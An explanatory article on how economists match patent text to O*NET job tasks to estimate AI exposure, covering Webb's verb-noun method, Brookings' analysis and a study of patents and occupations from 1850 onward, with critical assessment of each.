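# Using patent text and citations to forecast the spread of AI and its effects on jobs

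## What patents record and how they are linked to jobs

Patents are public records of inventions, and researchers have long used them to study technical change. Newer research uses them to make forecasts. Economists compare the wording of patents with official descriptions of jobs to estimate which work a technology could take over or assist. Other researchers trace citations between patents to estimate how fast a technology improves and how quickly its techniques spread among inventors, firms and places.

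Much of this work now concerns artificial intelligence. When Webb (2019) estimated which occupations AI would affect, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, too few firms had adopted the technology for anyone to measure its effect on employment. But inventors had already filed thousands of AI patents, which gave some idea of what the technology was for. Webb compared these patents with descriptions of what workers do from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations.

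### What a patent contains

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in a given country. In the United States that right normally lasts until 20 years after the earliest filing date. In exchange, the inventor has to disclose how the invention works. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) requires a description clear and full enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention.

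| Part | What it contains | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A few words naming the device or method, often with its purpose | The applicant |
| Abstract | A short summary of the technical content | The applicant |
| Description and drawings | The problem, earlier solutions, and at least one version of the invention in detail | The applicant |
| Claims | Numbered sentences that set the legal boundary of the invention | The applicant, who often narrows them after the examiner objects |
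| CPC codes | Labels for the technical field | The patent office |
| Citations | Earlier patents and other documents that bear on the invention | The applicant and the examiner |

"The applicant" usually means a patent attorney working for the inventor or the inventor's employer. Attorneys write to win legal protection, so claims tend to be broad and abstract. Federal rules, which MIT OpenCourseWare reprints, limit the abstract to 150 words. Webb judged the title to be the most useful part for an economist because it tends to name the invention's main application, while the longer texts are full of technical detail.

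The codes belong to the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the US and European patent offices run together. They are quite specific. Cash machines, for instance, have their own code, G07F 19/20. If a field matches a code, a researcher can collect every patent in it without reading any of them.

The US statute, in the text on FindLaw, requires the patent office to keep an application confidential and then publish it promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date. A USPTO notice traces this rule to the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999. Before the rule took effect, outsiders saw a US application only if the office granted the patent. Some applicants who seek no protection abroad can still keep theirs secret until a patent is granted. Forecasters therefore usually see an invention at least a year and a half after its inventor filed the application, which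 is a handicap in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### Why patents count as evidence of what a technology can do

Patents combine several properties that are hard to find together elsewhere. Each one is dated, and they cover industries from farm machinery to banking. The US series goes back to 1790, so researchers can test a method on earlier waves of technology whose effects they already know. A patent also usually makes clear what the invention is for, unlike figures on research spending or computer purchases.

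The main alternative to patents is expert opinion. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, argues that patents have two advantages over it: they cover applications that somebody has already developed, and they avoid experts' biases. Brookings, the Washington research institute, made a similar case for Webb's approach, arguing that nobody can work out which jobs AI might take over while people disagree about what AI can do.

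Both advantages are real but limited. The law requires a description from which a skilled person could build the invention, but not a product on sale or proof that the invention works cheaply and reliably. A patent is therefore good evidence that someone thought they knew how to do something. Patents avoid the expert's bias but introduce others, since firms choose what to patent, attorneys choose the words, and the researcher decides which patents count as "AI". Many useful techniques are never submitted for a patent.

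### How O\*NET describes a job

The job data compared with patents come mostly from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It lists each occupation's tasks in plain sentences. The public website, O\*NET OnLine, lists more than two dozen for bank tellers, including "Receive checks and cash for deposit, verify amounts, and check accuracy of deposit slips." Other tasks include cashing checks, answering the telephone, and selling savings bonds.

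O\*NET's *Task Statements* file contained 18,796 such sentences in release 30.2, from February 2026, and most of them have ratings. O\*NET calls a task "core" if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale, and "supplemental" otherwise. Researchers use the importance ratings as weights when they combine task scores into a score for the whole occupation. An occupation therefore scores higher if a machine can do its central task than if the machine can do only a minor one.

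O*NET has two weaknesses for forecasting. First, it changes slowly. The August 2026 release brought new task ratings for 205 of the 912 occupations for which workers and experts have supplied data, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Second, it describes American jobs. Few other countries have anything as detailed, so researchers elsewhere often map US tasks onto their own countries' occupations, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an IT developer in India may do rather different work from one in the United States.

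### Capability, exposure, adoption and displacement

Four terms in this literature are easily confused. Capability is what a technology can do, such as dispensing cash. Exposure is the degree to which a technology could perform or assist an occupation's tasks, so a cash dispenser creates high exposure for tellers and almost none for roofers. Adoption is actual use of the technology by firms or workers. Displacement is the loss of work or earnings when a technology takes over tasks that people did.

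Matching patents to tasks measures only exposure. Webb said that his measure did not capture adoption. He called it a leading indicator of technological change, which is in effect a prediction that firms will eventually adopt what inventors patent, and that prediction could prove wrong. He also noted that the measure misses indirect effects, such as the car's effect on demand for horse breeders, and any new tasks that a technology creates.

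del Rio-Chanona and colleagues press the point further. Exposure scores contain no wages, prices or installation costs, so they give no indication of whether a firm would gain by using the technology. Law, ethics and custom can also hold adoption back. Researchers do not even agree on what a high score means: the occupation might disappear, or it might change, or its workers might need retraining. RAND (2023), the policy research organization, found that by 1989 every occupation in the United States already had some exposure to technology patents. Most of those occupations still exist.

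### Why automating a task can raise or lower employment

Economists usually use the task model to reason about how adoption affects jobs. In this model, a firm needs a set of tasks done to produce anything, and it gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. The tasks do not substitute for one another. In an example from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, a car plant cannot make up for missing brakes by welding the chassis twice. When machines get better or cheaper, firms give them more tasks and need less labor for each unit of output.

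Employment in an occupation equals the labor needed per unit of output multiplied by the number of units. Automation that reduces labor per unit therefore lowers employment unless output grows enough to offset it. Output can grow because lower costs can reduce prices and increase sales. If automation removes a share *s* of the labor in each unit, output must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment the same. For example, output must grow by a quarter if *s* is one fifth, and double if *s* is one half.

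In the model, the effect on jobs can be positive or negative. Demand may rise a lot when prices fall, as it does for some goods that are expensive and scarce, or barely at all, as with refrigerators in a country where every household has one. The effect also depends on how much automation saves. In the "so-so automation" that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. The worker still loses the task, but prices hardly fall, so there are few extra sales to make up for the loss.

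In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks for workers counteract the displacement effect of automation. Using US industry data, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Patents on existing kinds of work provide little information about reinstatement, because O\*NET does not describe tasks that do not exist yet, so patents cannot be matched to them.

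Bank tellers are the standard example. Cash machines arrived in the United States in the 1970s, and banks installed them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the number of tellers in a typical urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches had become cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose 43%. Nationally, the number of teller jobs did not fall. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time on customer relationships and selling.

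A drop from 20 to 13 tellers per urban branch is a 35% cut, and it would have taken 54% more branches to offset it. With only 43% more, the number of urban tellers comes out about 7% lower, so something beyond these two figures must have held up the national total. Cash machines may not have caused the growth in branches either. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, credit deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s with enabling the long expansion. Tellers do show that employment can stay steady for decades despite heavy exposure, but they are weaker evidence that automation itself created the offsetting jobs.

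The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, a decline that Narayanan and colleagues attribute to technology and depositors' behavior. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010. On its *Tellers* page, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% decline by 2035.

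Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, attributes the loss of bank tellers' work to mobile banking, which removed customers' reason to visit a branch. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% by 2025. This is a problem for any method that compares inventions with tasks one at a time. A patent on a cash dispenser closely resembles the descriptions of a teller's tasks, but a patent on a banking app might not, even though tellers lost far more work to the app. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue more generally that exposure scores treat the existing work process as fixed, while the most powerful technologies often change it.

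### Comparing texts and counting citations

To link a patent to a job, researchers need a score for how similar the patent's text is to the descriptions of the job's tasks. One method compares verb-noun pairs, which consist of a verb and its object. From a patent title such as "Method for diagnosing diseases", a program extracts the pair (diagnose, disease). From a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition, it extracts (diagnose, condition). Anyone can see from the pairs why a task scored high. But the program needs some way to recognize that "disease" and "condition" are close in meaning, and it ignores the rest of the sentence.

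A newer method uses a language model to turn the whole text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text's meaning. Similar texts have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

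Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the teller's task of paying out money were (3, 4), a patent on a cash dispenser (4, 3), and a patent on a welding robot (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The similarity score for the task and the dispenser is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The score for the task and the robot is (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0. Embeddings capture context that word pairs miss, though del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that it is hard to explain a particular score. A high score also means only that two texts are about similar things. A device that helps tellers count cash could score as high against their task sentences as a machine that pays out cash without them.

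Citations link patents to each other and contain no direct information about jobs. A patent's backward citations are the earlier documents it cites, and its forward citations are the later patents that cite it. Researchers treat a large number of forward citations as a sign that later inventors built on the work, although patent examiners add some of the citations. Citations also connect millions of patents into a network, which researchers can search for inventions that many others depend on. Backward citations are complete when the office grants the patent, but forward citations take years to build up, so raw counts of them understate the importance of new patents relative to old ones. This bias matters most for young technologies, which are the ones forecasters most want to judge.

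## Webb's word matching between patents and job tasks

Michael Webb developed his method of comparing verb-noun pairs as a doctoral student in economics at Stanford University. An early version of his paper dates from May 2019 and the last revision from January 2020. The two versions differ most in their conclusions. In the May version, Webb warned readers not to take his results as a prediction of automation or job losses. In the revision, he tested his scores on the history of software and industrial robots, then used that history to predict AI's effect on wages.

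### From patent titles to verb-noun pairs

Webb first identified the patents that covered AI, software or robots. According to Webb, no CPC code or group of codes corresponds directly to any of these technologies, so he searched the titles and abstracts in Google's patent database for keywords. A patent counted as AI if it contained "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model". The only keyword for robots was "robot". For software he accepted "software", "computer" or "program", unless the text also contained a hardware term such as "chip" or "circuit". To count each invention once, Webb kept only the earliest application when inventors had filed in several countries.

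| Technology | Patents | Pairs found in titles | Examples of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 16,485 | 8,264 | recognize speech, predict prognosis, detect fraud |
| Software | 1,371,026 | 711,214 | record reservation, store data, detect malware |
| Robots | 114,496 | 54,238 | clean window, weld part, move workpiece |

The AI list is narrow. Its six terms all come from machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The list omits the phrase "machine learning" itself, so a patent that used that phrase but none of the six terms did not count as an AI patent.

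Next, a parsing program analyzed the grammar of each title and extracted each verb that had a direct object, together with that object. It reduced the words to their dictionary forms, so "predicting" and "predicted" both became "predict", and Webb dropped verbs such as "use" and "have" that don't describe a capability. From a title about predicting response times in a service environment, the program extracted (predict, time). The parser was about 92% accurate on a standard test of grammatical analysis.

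Many titles have no verb with an object, though. "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning" gives no pair, and neither does "voice recognition", because "recognition" is a noun. The AI patents produced an average of half a pair each, so at least half of them contributed nothing to the scores.

### From pairs to a score for each occupation

Patents and job descriptions often name the same thing at different levels of generality. A task may mention "animals" where a patent mentions "mammals", and a thesaurus would not link the two words because they are not synonyms. Webb therefore used WordNet, a Princeton University database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For example, "economist" falls under "social scientist", then "scientist", then "person", and so on up to "entity". He replaced each noun with its category at a fixed level, so at the level of "person" the pair (recognize, economist)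 becomes (recognize, person).

Narrow WordNet categories keep different meanings apart, but they exclude any noun that exists only at a broader level. At level 5, Webb would have lost more than a quarter of the pairs from O\*NET. He chose level 3, which is broader, and found very similar patterns at levels 2, 4 and 5.

A pair's score is the share of all pairs in a technology's patent titles that have the same verb and noun category. If pairs similar to (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1% of the AI pairs, then (diagnose, condition) scores 0.001 wherever it appears in a job description. To save computing time, Webb used only the most common pairs, which together made up 80% of the total. For AI, that left about 1,000 distinct pairs.

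Each task also has a weight, which Webb calculated by averaging O\*NET's ratings of how often workers do the task, how important it is and how relevant it is to the occupation. He scaled the weights so that they add up to one within an occupation. The exposure score is then:

Exposure = Σ(*w* × *s*) / Σ(*w* × *n*)

Both sums run over the occupation's tasks. For each task, *w* is the weight, *s* is the total score of its pairs, and *n* is the number of pairs. The result is a weighted average score per pair, so an occupation does not score higher just because its O\*NET description is longer.

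Webb illustrated the calculation with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and location data to help farmers manage their fields. He published the figures for six of their 22 tasks. The pair scores below are his, multiplied by 100 to give percentages, and the last two columns apply the formula.

| Task (shortened) | *w* | Pairs and their scores | *w* × *s* | *w* × *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
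| Develop soil sampling grids and identify sites for testing | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050, identify site 0.234, test characteristic 0.084 | 0.0184 | 0.150 |
| Maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0 | 0 | 0.049 |
| Analyze geospatial data to determine its implications for farming | 0.048 | analyze data 0.469, determine implication 0.837 | 0.0627 | 0.096 |
| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0, reduce impact 0.151 | 0.0072 | 0.096 |
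| Install and maintain sensors and controls | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Identify areas that need pesticide | 0.038 | identify area 0.234, analyze data 0.469, determine movement 0.502 | 0.0458 | 0.114 |
| Total | | | 0.1341 | 0.550 |

Dividing 0.1341 by 0.550 gives about 0.24, so the average pair in these tasks resembles 0.24% of the pairs in AI patent titles. That score is high, since Webb's chart of AI scores for all occupations in the May version runs only from 0 to about 0.2 on the same scale. The technicians' other 16 tasks would change their final figure. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of seven exposure measures, reports that Webb's scores run from 0 to 1.49 with a mean of 0.42. Those figures must come from a later set of scores on a different scale, so the 0.42 mean does not make 0.24 below average.

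In the table, two tasks that involve analyzing geospatial data account for four fifths of the score's numerator. The highest-scoring pair, (determine, implication), is also the vaguest. AI patents are often about determining something, such as a delivery route or a risk, and a broad WordNet category probably groups some of those nouns with "implication". Sites and areas have identical scores, presumably because they share a category too.

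### Checks against two earlier studies

Webb first checked his scores against earlier research. One comparison was with a 2017 study of lawyers by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who interviewed computer scientists, legal technology developers and practicing lawyers and rated how much automation would affect each kind of legal work. Webb matched eight of their categories to pairs from O\*NET. Remus and Levy had rated six of them "light", and all six had an AI score of zero. Of the two they had rated "moderate", legal analysis and strategy scored above zero and document drafting scored zero. Webb treated any positive score as "moderate", so his ratings agreed with theirs on seven of the eight categories, or 95.4% when he weighted them by the hours that law firms billed.

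The 95.4% is less impressive than it looks. A rule that gave every category a zero would have been right on six of the eight, or about 64% by hours, so the improvement depends on one category. Webb also left out document review, the only work Remus and Levy rated "strong", because he had no O\*NET pair to match with it. AI patents for this work existed, but their titles described "providing electronic discovery", which the program could not connect with reviewing documents. Webb disclosed the problem and called the percentages merely indicative. His zeros for legal writing and document drafting look worse than they did in 2019, since language models now do both.

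Webb also compared his software scores with a 2003 argument by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, whose steps a programmer can write down, and complement people in non-routine analytical and interpersonal work. The scores fit this argument, since they were higher for occupations with a lot of routine manual or routine cognitive work and lower for those with a lot of analytical or interpersonal work. But the relationship was loose. Software exposure explained about 12% of the variation in routine manual work and only 3% to 4% in the other three kinds.

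### Robots and software from 1980 to 2010

To find out what happens to people whose tasks a technology can do, Webb studied employment and wages in the United States between 1980 and 2010, when both industrial robots and software spread widely. He compared occupations within the same industry, measuring changes in each one's wages and share of the industry's employment. Comparing within industries removes the influence of events that affect a whole industry, such as a surge of cheap imports. He also controlled for workers' education and pay, and for how easily firms could move the work abroad, since offshoring might otherwise explain why exposed occupations declined.

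Webb expressed the results as the difference between an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure and one at the 75th.

| Technology | Change in share of industry employment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9% to 18% lower | 8% to 14% lower |
| Software | 7% to 11% lower | 2% to 6% lower |

These are relative declines. An 18% fall would take an occupation from 5% of an industry's workforce to 4.1%, and the number of people in that occupation could still rise if the industry grew fast enough.

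Webb's design compares occupations within an industry, so it does not capture how growth in the industry's total output affects the total number of jobs. For example, the spread of bank branches helped keep the number of tellers steady. Webb's estimates are therefore good evidence that exposed occupations declined relative to others in the same industry, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs robots or software eliminated.

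Exposure alone also explained little of the variation in how occupations fared. The declines are averages over hundreds of jobs, and many occupations did much better or worse than their scores would suggest. Someone with Webb's scores in 1980 would have known which group of occupations was likelier to shrink, but would often have been wrong about a particular occupation.

### Whether a fit to the past is a forecast

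Webb regards the historical test as a strength of patents. In the interview *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023), he called the results for robots and software "reasonably compelling". His measure rated parking lot attendants as highly exposed to software, and ticket machines did take over much of their work. It rated barbers and podiatrists as barely exposed. He had also worked on steam and electricity, but left them out of the paper because the old documents needed too much preparation.

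The test is useful because Webb built the scores from text alone, without fitting them to employment data, so high-scoring occupations were not guaranteed to decline. If the matching had been mostly noise, exposed occupations should have done about as well as the rest.

But nobody could have made this forecast in 1980. The May version of the paper searches an October 2017 copy of the patent database with no cutoff date, so its software and robot scores reflect inventions from decades after the period began. The O\*NET job descriptions did not exist in 1980 either, and a description written after software had changed an occupation may no longer mention the tasks that software took over. Economists also knew by 2019 that middle-wage jobs had declined in the computer era, so Webb knew roughly what a successful result would look like. A stricter test would use only the patents and job descriptions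 available at the start of a period, and then check what followed.

Webb's evidence also comes from only two technologies, robots and software, which had rather different effects on wages. Using its own patent-based measure, RAND found no meaningful relationship between an occupation's exposure to technology in general and its employment growth, but a positive one for some categories of AI. So the negative effect Webb measured does not hold generally for occupations with many related patents.

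### The forecast for AI

The occupations Webb found most exposed to AI included clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that this list made sense to him. Laboratory technicians interpret images under microscopes, and AI was already reading eye scans well. While Webb worked at DeepMind, the AI company used AI to run a data center's cooling system, which is similar to operating a power plant. The least exposed occupations were animal caretakers, food preparation workers, mail carriers, college professors and performers.

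Exposure to AI rises with pay until about the 88th percentile and then drops, so chief executives are less exposed than accountants. By contrast, exposure to robots is highest in low-paid jobs, and exposure to software is highest in middle-paid ones. Better-educated workers are more exposed to AI. Older workers are more exposed than those starting out, and exposure peaks at around age 40. Webb attributes this peak partly to the education and experience that the exposed jobs require. At every age, men work in more exposed occupations than women do.

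Webb argued that machine learning works best when there is plenty of recorded data, when a computer can measure success immediately, and when it can act through electronic controls. Running a power plant meets all three conditions, while leading a team meets none, since the relevant conversations go unrecorded and success takes years to judge. His AI scores were much more strongly related to ratings of non-routine analytical work than his software scores were. Interpersonal work was only weakly related to his scores for AI, software and robots.

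Webb projected AI's effect on wages by assuming that it would follow the historical pattern of long-run substitution. He took the relationship between exposure and wages that he had measured for the earlier technologies and applied it to the AI scores. He projected that AI would reduce the 90:10 wage ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, by 4% if its effect was as large as that of software and by 9% if it was as large as that of robots. Inequality falls in this projection because AI lowers the wages of well-paid people. Webb expected no effect on the top 1%, whose jobs are less exposed.

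This could take about three decades, since the estimates come from a 30-year period and new technologies tend to spread slowly. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that electricity and computers each took around 30 years to reach half of their eventual adoption. His most extreme example was the telephone. An automatic switching system existed by 1892, but the number of operators in the United States peaked in 1920, and the last manual exchange closed around 1980. AT&T automated the big cities first, because replacing the equipment in a rural exchange was expensive and might save only one person's wages.

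The wage forecast depends on AI replacing workers, and Webb had given good reasons to doubt this in May 2019. He thought that astronomers' high score probably reflected AI's usefulness to them as a tool. A program that diagnoses illnesses could replace doctors, help them make better diagnoses or lead them to specialize in other work. He wrote that economists did not yet understand well what determines whether a technology replaces workers or complements them. By the time of the revision, evidence from robots and software had made replacement more plausible, but the problem remained because those technologies mostly affected people with less education and bargaining power than optometrists and chemical engineers. In 2023, Webb also noted that many of the most exposed occupations are the most regulated. Doctors and lawyers have professional bodies that can slow adoption or keep a human in charge.

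The available patents also limited the forecast. Inventors had filed few patents on AI that works with text before 2020, and Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that large language models seemed to him "a completely different thing" from the AI he had studied. He also mentioned a study by researchers at OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, that put interpreters, translators and writers among the occupations most exposed to the model. As in Webb's forecast, exposure peaked among well-paid jobs, so his broad pattern by pay held up better than his list of occupations.

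### How Brookings used the scores

Webb shared his scores with Muro, Whiton and Maxim at Brookings, who combined them with 2017 data on employment, pay, industries and places in *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019). They found that 740 of Webb's 769 occupations shared at least one verb-noun pair with AI patents. Their earlier work, which used expert forecasts from the consultancy McKinsey, had suggested that automation threatened low-paid workers most. With Webb's scores the order largely reversed, and they concluded that AI would affect better-paid and better-educated workers most, along with some people in manufacturing and agriculture.

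Muro and colleagues standardized the scores, so zero is the average and each unit is one standard deviation. Workers with a bachelor's degree averaged 0.21, and those who had not finished high school averaged 0.00. Agriculture scored 1.21, manufacturing 0.61, and hotels and restaurants −0.84. San Jose, in Silicon Valley, was the most exposed of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, followed by the farming center of Bakersfield. Las Vegas was near the bottom, although Nevada had been among the most exposed states in their earlier study.

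Muro and colleagues also sorted jobs into three levels of exposure. About 18% of US jobs, or 25 million, had high exposure, 34% had medium exposure and 48% had low exposure or none. They inferred that the coming disruption would be significant but relatively confined. The 18% cannot support that conclusion, because they defined high exposure as a score more than 0.78 standard deviations above the average, and about 22% of cases in any bell-shaped distribution lie above that line. The same calculation would put roughly a fifth of jobs in the high group whether a technology transformed the whole economy or hardly mattered. Standardized scores can rank occupations, but they don't measure how large the total effect will be.

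Muro and colleagues were more careful about what exposure means for workers, and left open whether the effect would be good or bad. They noted that image recognition affects just two of the 29 tasks O\*NET lists for radiologists, and suggested that the number of radiologists might even rise. But they added that job losses were likely, given the precedents of robots and software.

In a separate commentary, Brookings treated the most common pairs as a guide to AI's capabilities, calling the table "something of a Rosetta Stone". Pairs such as (detect, abnormality) pointed to machine perception, and pairs such as (predict, prognosis) to judgments previously made by skilled professionals. Brookings argued that patents probably predict better than experts' opinions because applicants must pay to file them. Webb made the same argument in 2023 and put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 per patent. The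 cost discourages frivolous filings, but it is small for a large technology company, and companies also file patents to block competitors or to have something to trade in a legal dispute. Patents are therefore weaker evidence of future use than the argument assumes.

### How far to trust a single score

Webb called both his own measure and OpenAI's "very noisy" in 2023. He had noticed a false positive in his robot scores, which ranked elevator installers and repairers among the most exposed occupations even though robots were not close to working in elevator shafts. Matching on verbs and broad noun categories makes this kind of mistake easy, because machinery installation and robot patents both involve moving and controlling equipment.

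Muro and colleagues' table also contains some strange results. Computer programmers scored 1.96 and web developers −0.07, though the two do similar work. Dental hygienists scored 0.60 and dental assistants −0.79. Differences this large between related jobs probably come more from how O\*NET words their tasks than from what AI can do.

Webb dealt with the noise by averaging over many occupations, as he did in his charts by pay. Averaging works well for random errors, such as an odd choice of verb in one task description, but it does not correct errors that affect a whole group of occupations in the same way. If inventors had filed few patents on AI that writes, for example, then writers, translators and paralegals would all score too low, and so would their average.

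Other patent-based scores do not always agree with Webb's either. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) matched patents to occupations with a different algorithm, and its scores had no correlation with Webb's AI scores. Part of the difference arises because the study covered patents for a far wider range of digital technologies, but even its narrower scores for AI and software had no strong correlation with his. However, Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* found that two popular scores not based on patents largely measure how much mental work a job involves, while Webb's does not.

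In 2019, Webb suggested using embeddings to catch some of the missed matches. They might have connected the electronic discovery patents with the task of reviewing documents. He expected embeddings to make the method less transparent, and most researchers who have matched AI patents to tasks since then have accepted that loss.

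## Two centuries of patents matched to occupations

Webb compared patents from several decades with recent job descriptions from O\*NET. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to match each decade's patents with the work people did in that decade, starting in 1850. They also included patents of every kind, from woodworking machines to software. They measured how exposed occupations fared, then used the estimates in an economic model to project what AI might do over the next ten years. *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* published the study with comments by William Kerr and Christina Patterson and a summary of the conference discussion.

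### Job descriptions for 1850

The US Department of Labor's Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the forerunner of O\*NET, first appeared in 1939, and no comparable source covers earlier decades. Liu and colleagues therefore generated task descriptions using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that can search the web. They gave it the name of each census occupation and the year, for every census from 1850 to 2010 except 1890, for which individual records are not available. They instructed it to list the occupation's daily tasks in the style of O\*NET, keep the answer specific to the period, and name its sources. It generated 84,393 task descriptions, about 14 per occupation in each decade. The list for steel mills in 1910, for example, includes unloading iron ore from railcars and regulating the flow of molten iron from the furnace.

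The patent data covered about 12 million US patents issued between 1836 and 2024. The digitized text of old patents varies a lot in quality, so Liu and colleagues first used a smaller language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to summarize each patent. Each summary described what the invention does, what is new about it, how producers could use it at the time, and which industries were likely to want it. They then converted the summaries and the task descriptions into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each.

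### When a task counts as exposed

Liu and colleagues next calculated the cosine similarity between tasks and patents from the same era. Because language changes over time, they subtracted each year's average similarity from the scores. They counted a patent as related to a task if the pair's score was in the top 5% for that decade's tasks. For tasks in 1940, they set the cutoff using patents issued from 1920 to 1959. A task's exposure is the share of all patents issued over the following 10 or 20 years that score above the cutoff.

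Each occupation gets two scores. Mean exposure is the average across its tasks, and concentration is the variance, which measures how unevenly exposure is spread among them. Suppose two occupations have four tasks each. In the first, 5% of new patents relate to each task, while in the second, 20% relate to one task and none to the rest. Both have a mean exposure of 5%, but concentration is 0 in the first and 75 squared percentage points in the second.

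Liu and colleagues expected jobs to be safer when a technology's effects are concentrated in a few of a worker's tasks. The automatic telephone exchange took over nearly everything a telephone operator did. A tool that fills in expense reports for an academic economist removes one minor task and leaves more time for research, which may make the economist more valuable.

Many of the matches are sensible. Patents on automatic exchanges match telephone operators, a refrigerator patent matches ice dealers, and a washing machine patent matches laundresses. Others are less sensible. A patent on a cotton picker's spindle matches textile weavers, although the machine did the work of farm laborers. A patent on a calculating machine matches accountants' task of preparing financial statements, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may have helped accountants more than it replaced them.

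Because the 5% cutoff is fixed, the scores indicate which tasks a decade's inventions were aimed at but not how much invention there was. A decade of major breakthroughs could therefore have much the same scores as a quiet one. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect on employment separately for each decade.

Woodworking machinery contributed most to exposure before 1920, and software, networking and security systems contributed most after 1980. According to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, the share of exposure from manual tasks fell from about 88% in 1850 to 60% in 2010, while the share from cognitive tasks rose from about 8% to 36%.

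### Separating cause from coincidence

Any decline in exposed occupations could have had causes other than the inventions. Firms may invent machines for jobs in which workers are becoming scarce or expensive, and studies of automation patents have found evidence that wages influence invention in this way. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for inventions whose causes were unrelated to the occupations they affected.

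They started from breakthrough patents, which differ from the patents before them and resemble the ones after them. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper that shares three of the four authors, describes how to find these patents by comparing texts.

Liu and colleagues used breakthroughs in one technical field to predict the number of patents in other fields 5 to 20 years later, giving more weight to fields with similar texts. For example, breakthroughs in information storage (CPC class G11) predict the growth of computing patents (G06) in the 1980s and 1990s. They combined these predictions with the share of each field's patents that had resembled a given task in the previous decade to predict each task's exposure. They used this predicted exposure as an instrumental variable, estimating the effect on employment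 from only the part of actual exposure that the prediction accounts for.

Using the instrument hardly changed the estimates. Over ten years, the effect of mean exposure was −13.5 percentage points with the instrument and −13.2 without it. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that inventors' choice of targets does not drive their results.

The argument is valid only if a breakthrough in one field affects jobs solely through later patents in related fields. This may not be true of railways. Liu and colleagues' method uses railway breakthroughs to predict later patents on road vehicles, but railways could also have changed the work of wagon drivers directly by taking freight off the roads. The instrument makes a causal interpretation more plausible but does not prove it.

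Neither version is a forecast, however. The ten-year estimates relate a decade's patents to employment growth in that same decade, so a forecaster at the start of the decade would not have had the patents yet. The instrument also requires years of later patents to show which inventions were breakthroughs.

### How exposed occupations fared

The table shows the estimates with the instrument. Each figure is the change in employment growth, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation higher on that score.

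| Sample | Period of growth | Mean exposure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations, 1850–2020 | 10 years | −13.5 | +6.4 |
| All occupations, 1850–2020 | 20 years | −23.7 | +10.0 |
| Occupations in each industry, 1910–2020 | 10 years | −8.1 | +4.1 |
| Occupations in each industry, 1910–2020 | 20 years | −16.2 | +8.4 |

As Liu and colleagues expected, exposed occupations grew more slowly, and concentration offset part of the loss. The effects of a given decade's patents on employment kept growing for about five decades and then leveled off. This slow response is the best reason to think patents could help with forecasting, since much of the effect comes long after the patents are public.

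A 13-point difference over a decade is large, but the standard deviation of occupations' growth is about 75 points. The two exposure scores explain only about 2% of the variation in ten-year growth within a given decade. Like Webb's scores, they give some indication of how exposed occupations fare on average but are little help in predicting the growth of any particular one.

Part of the effect may reflect the long decline of manual work. Manual tasks have been the most exposed, and manual occupations have shrunk for many reasons, including imports and changes in what people buy. To check this, Liu and colleagues controlled for the share of each occupation's tasks that were manual or cognitive. They call the drop in the estimate modest, but in their appendix the ten-year effect of mean exposure falls from about 13 points to about 7, which is still statistically significant. The effect of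 concentration also shrinks sharply. The more cautious reading is that technology reduced employment in exposed occupations, but by much less than the main estimates.

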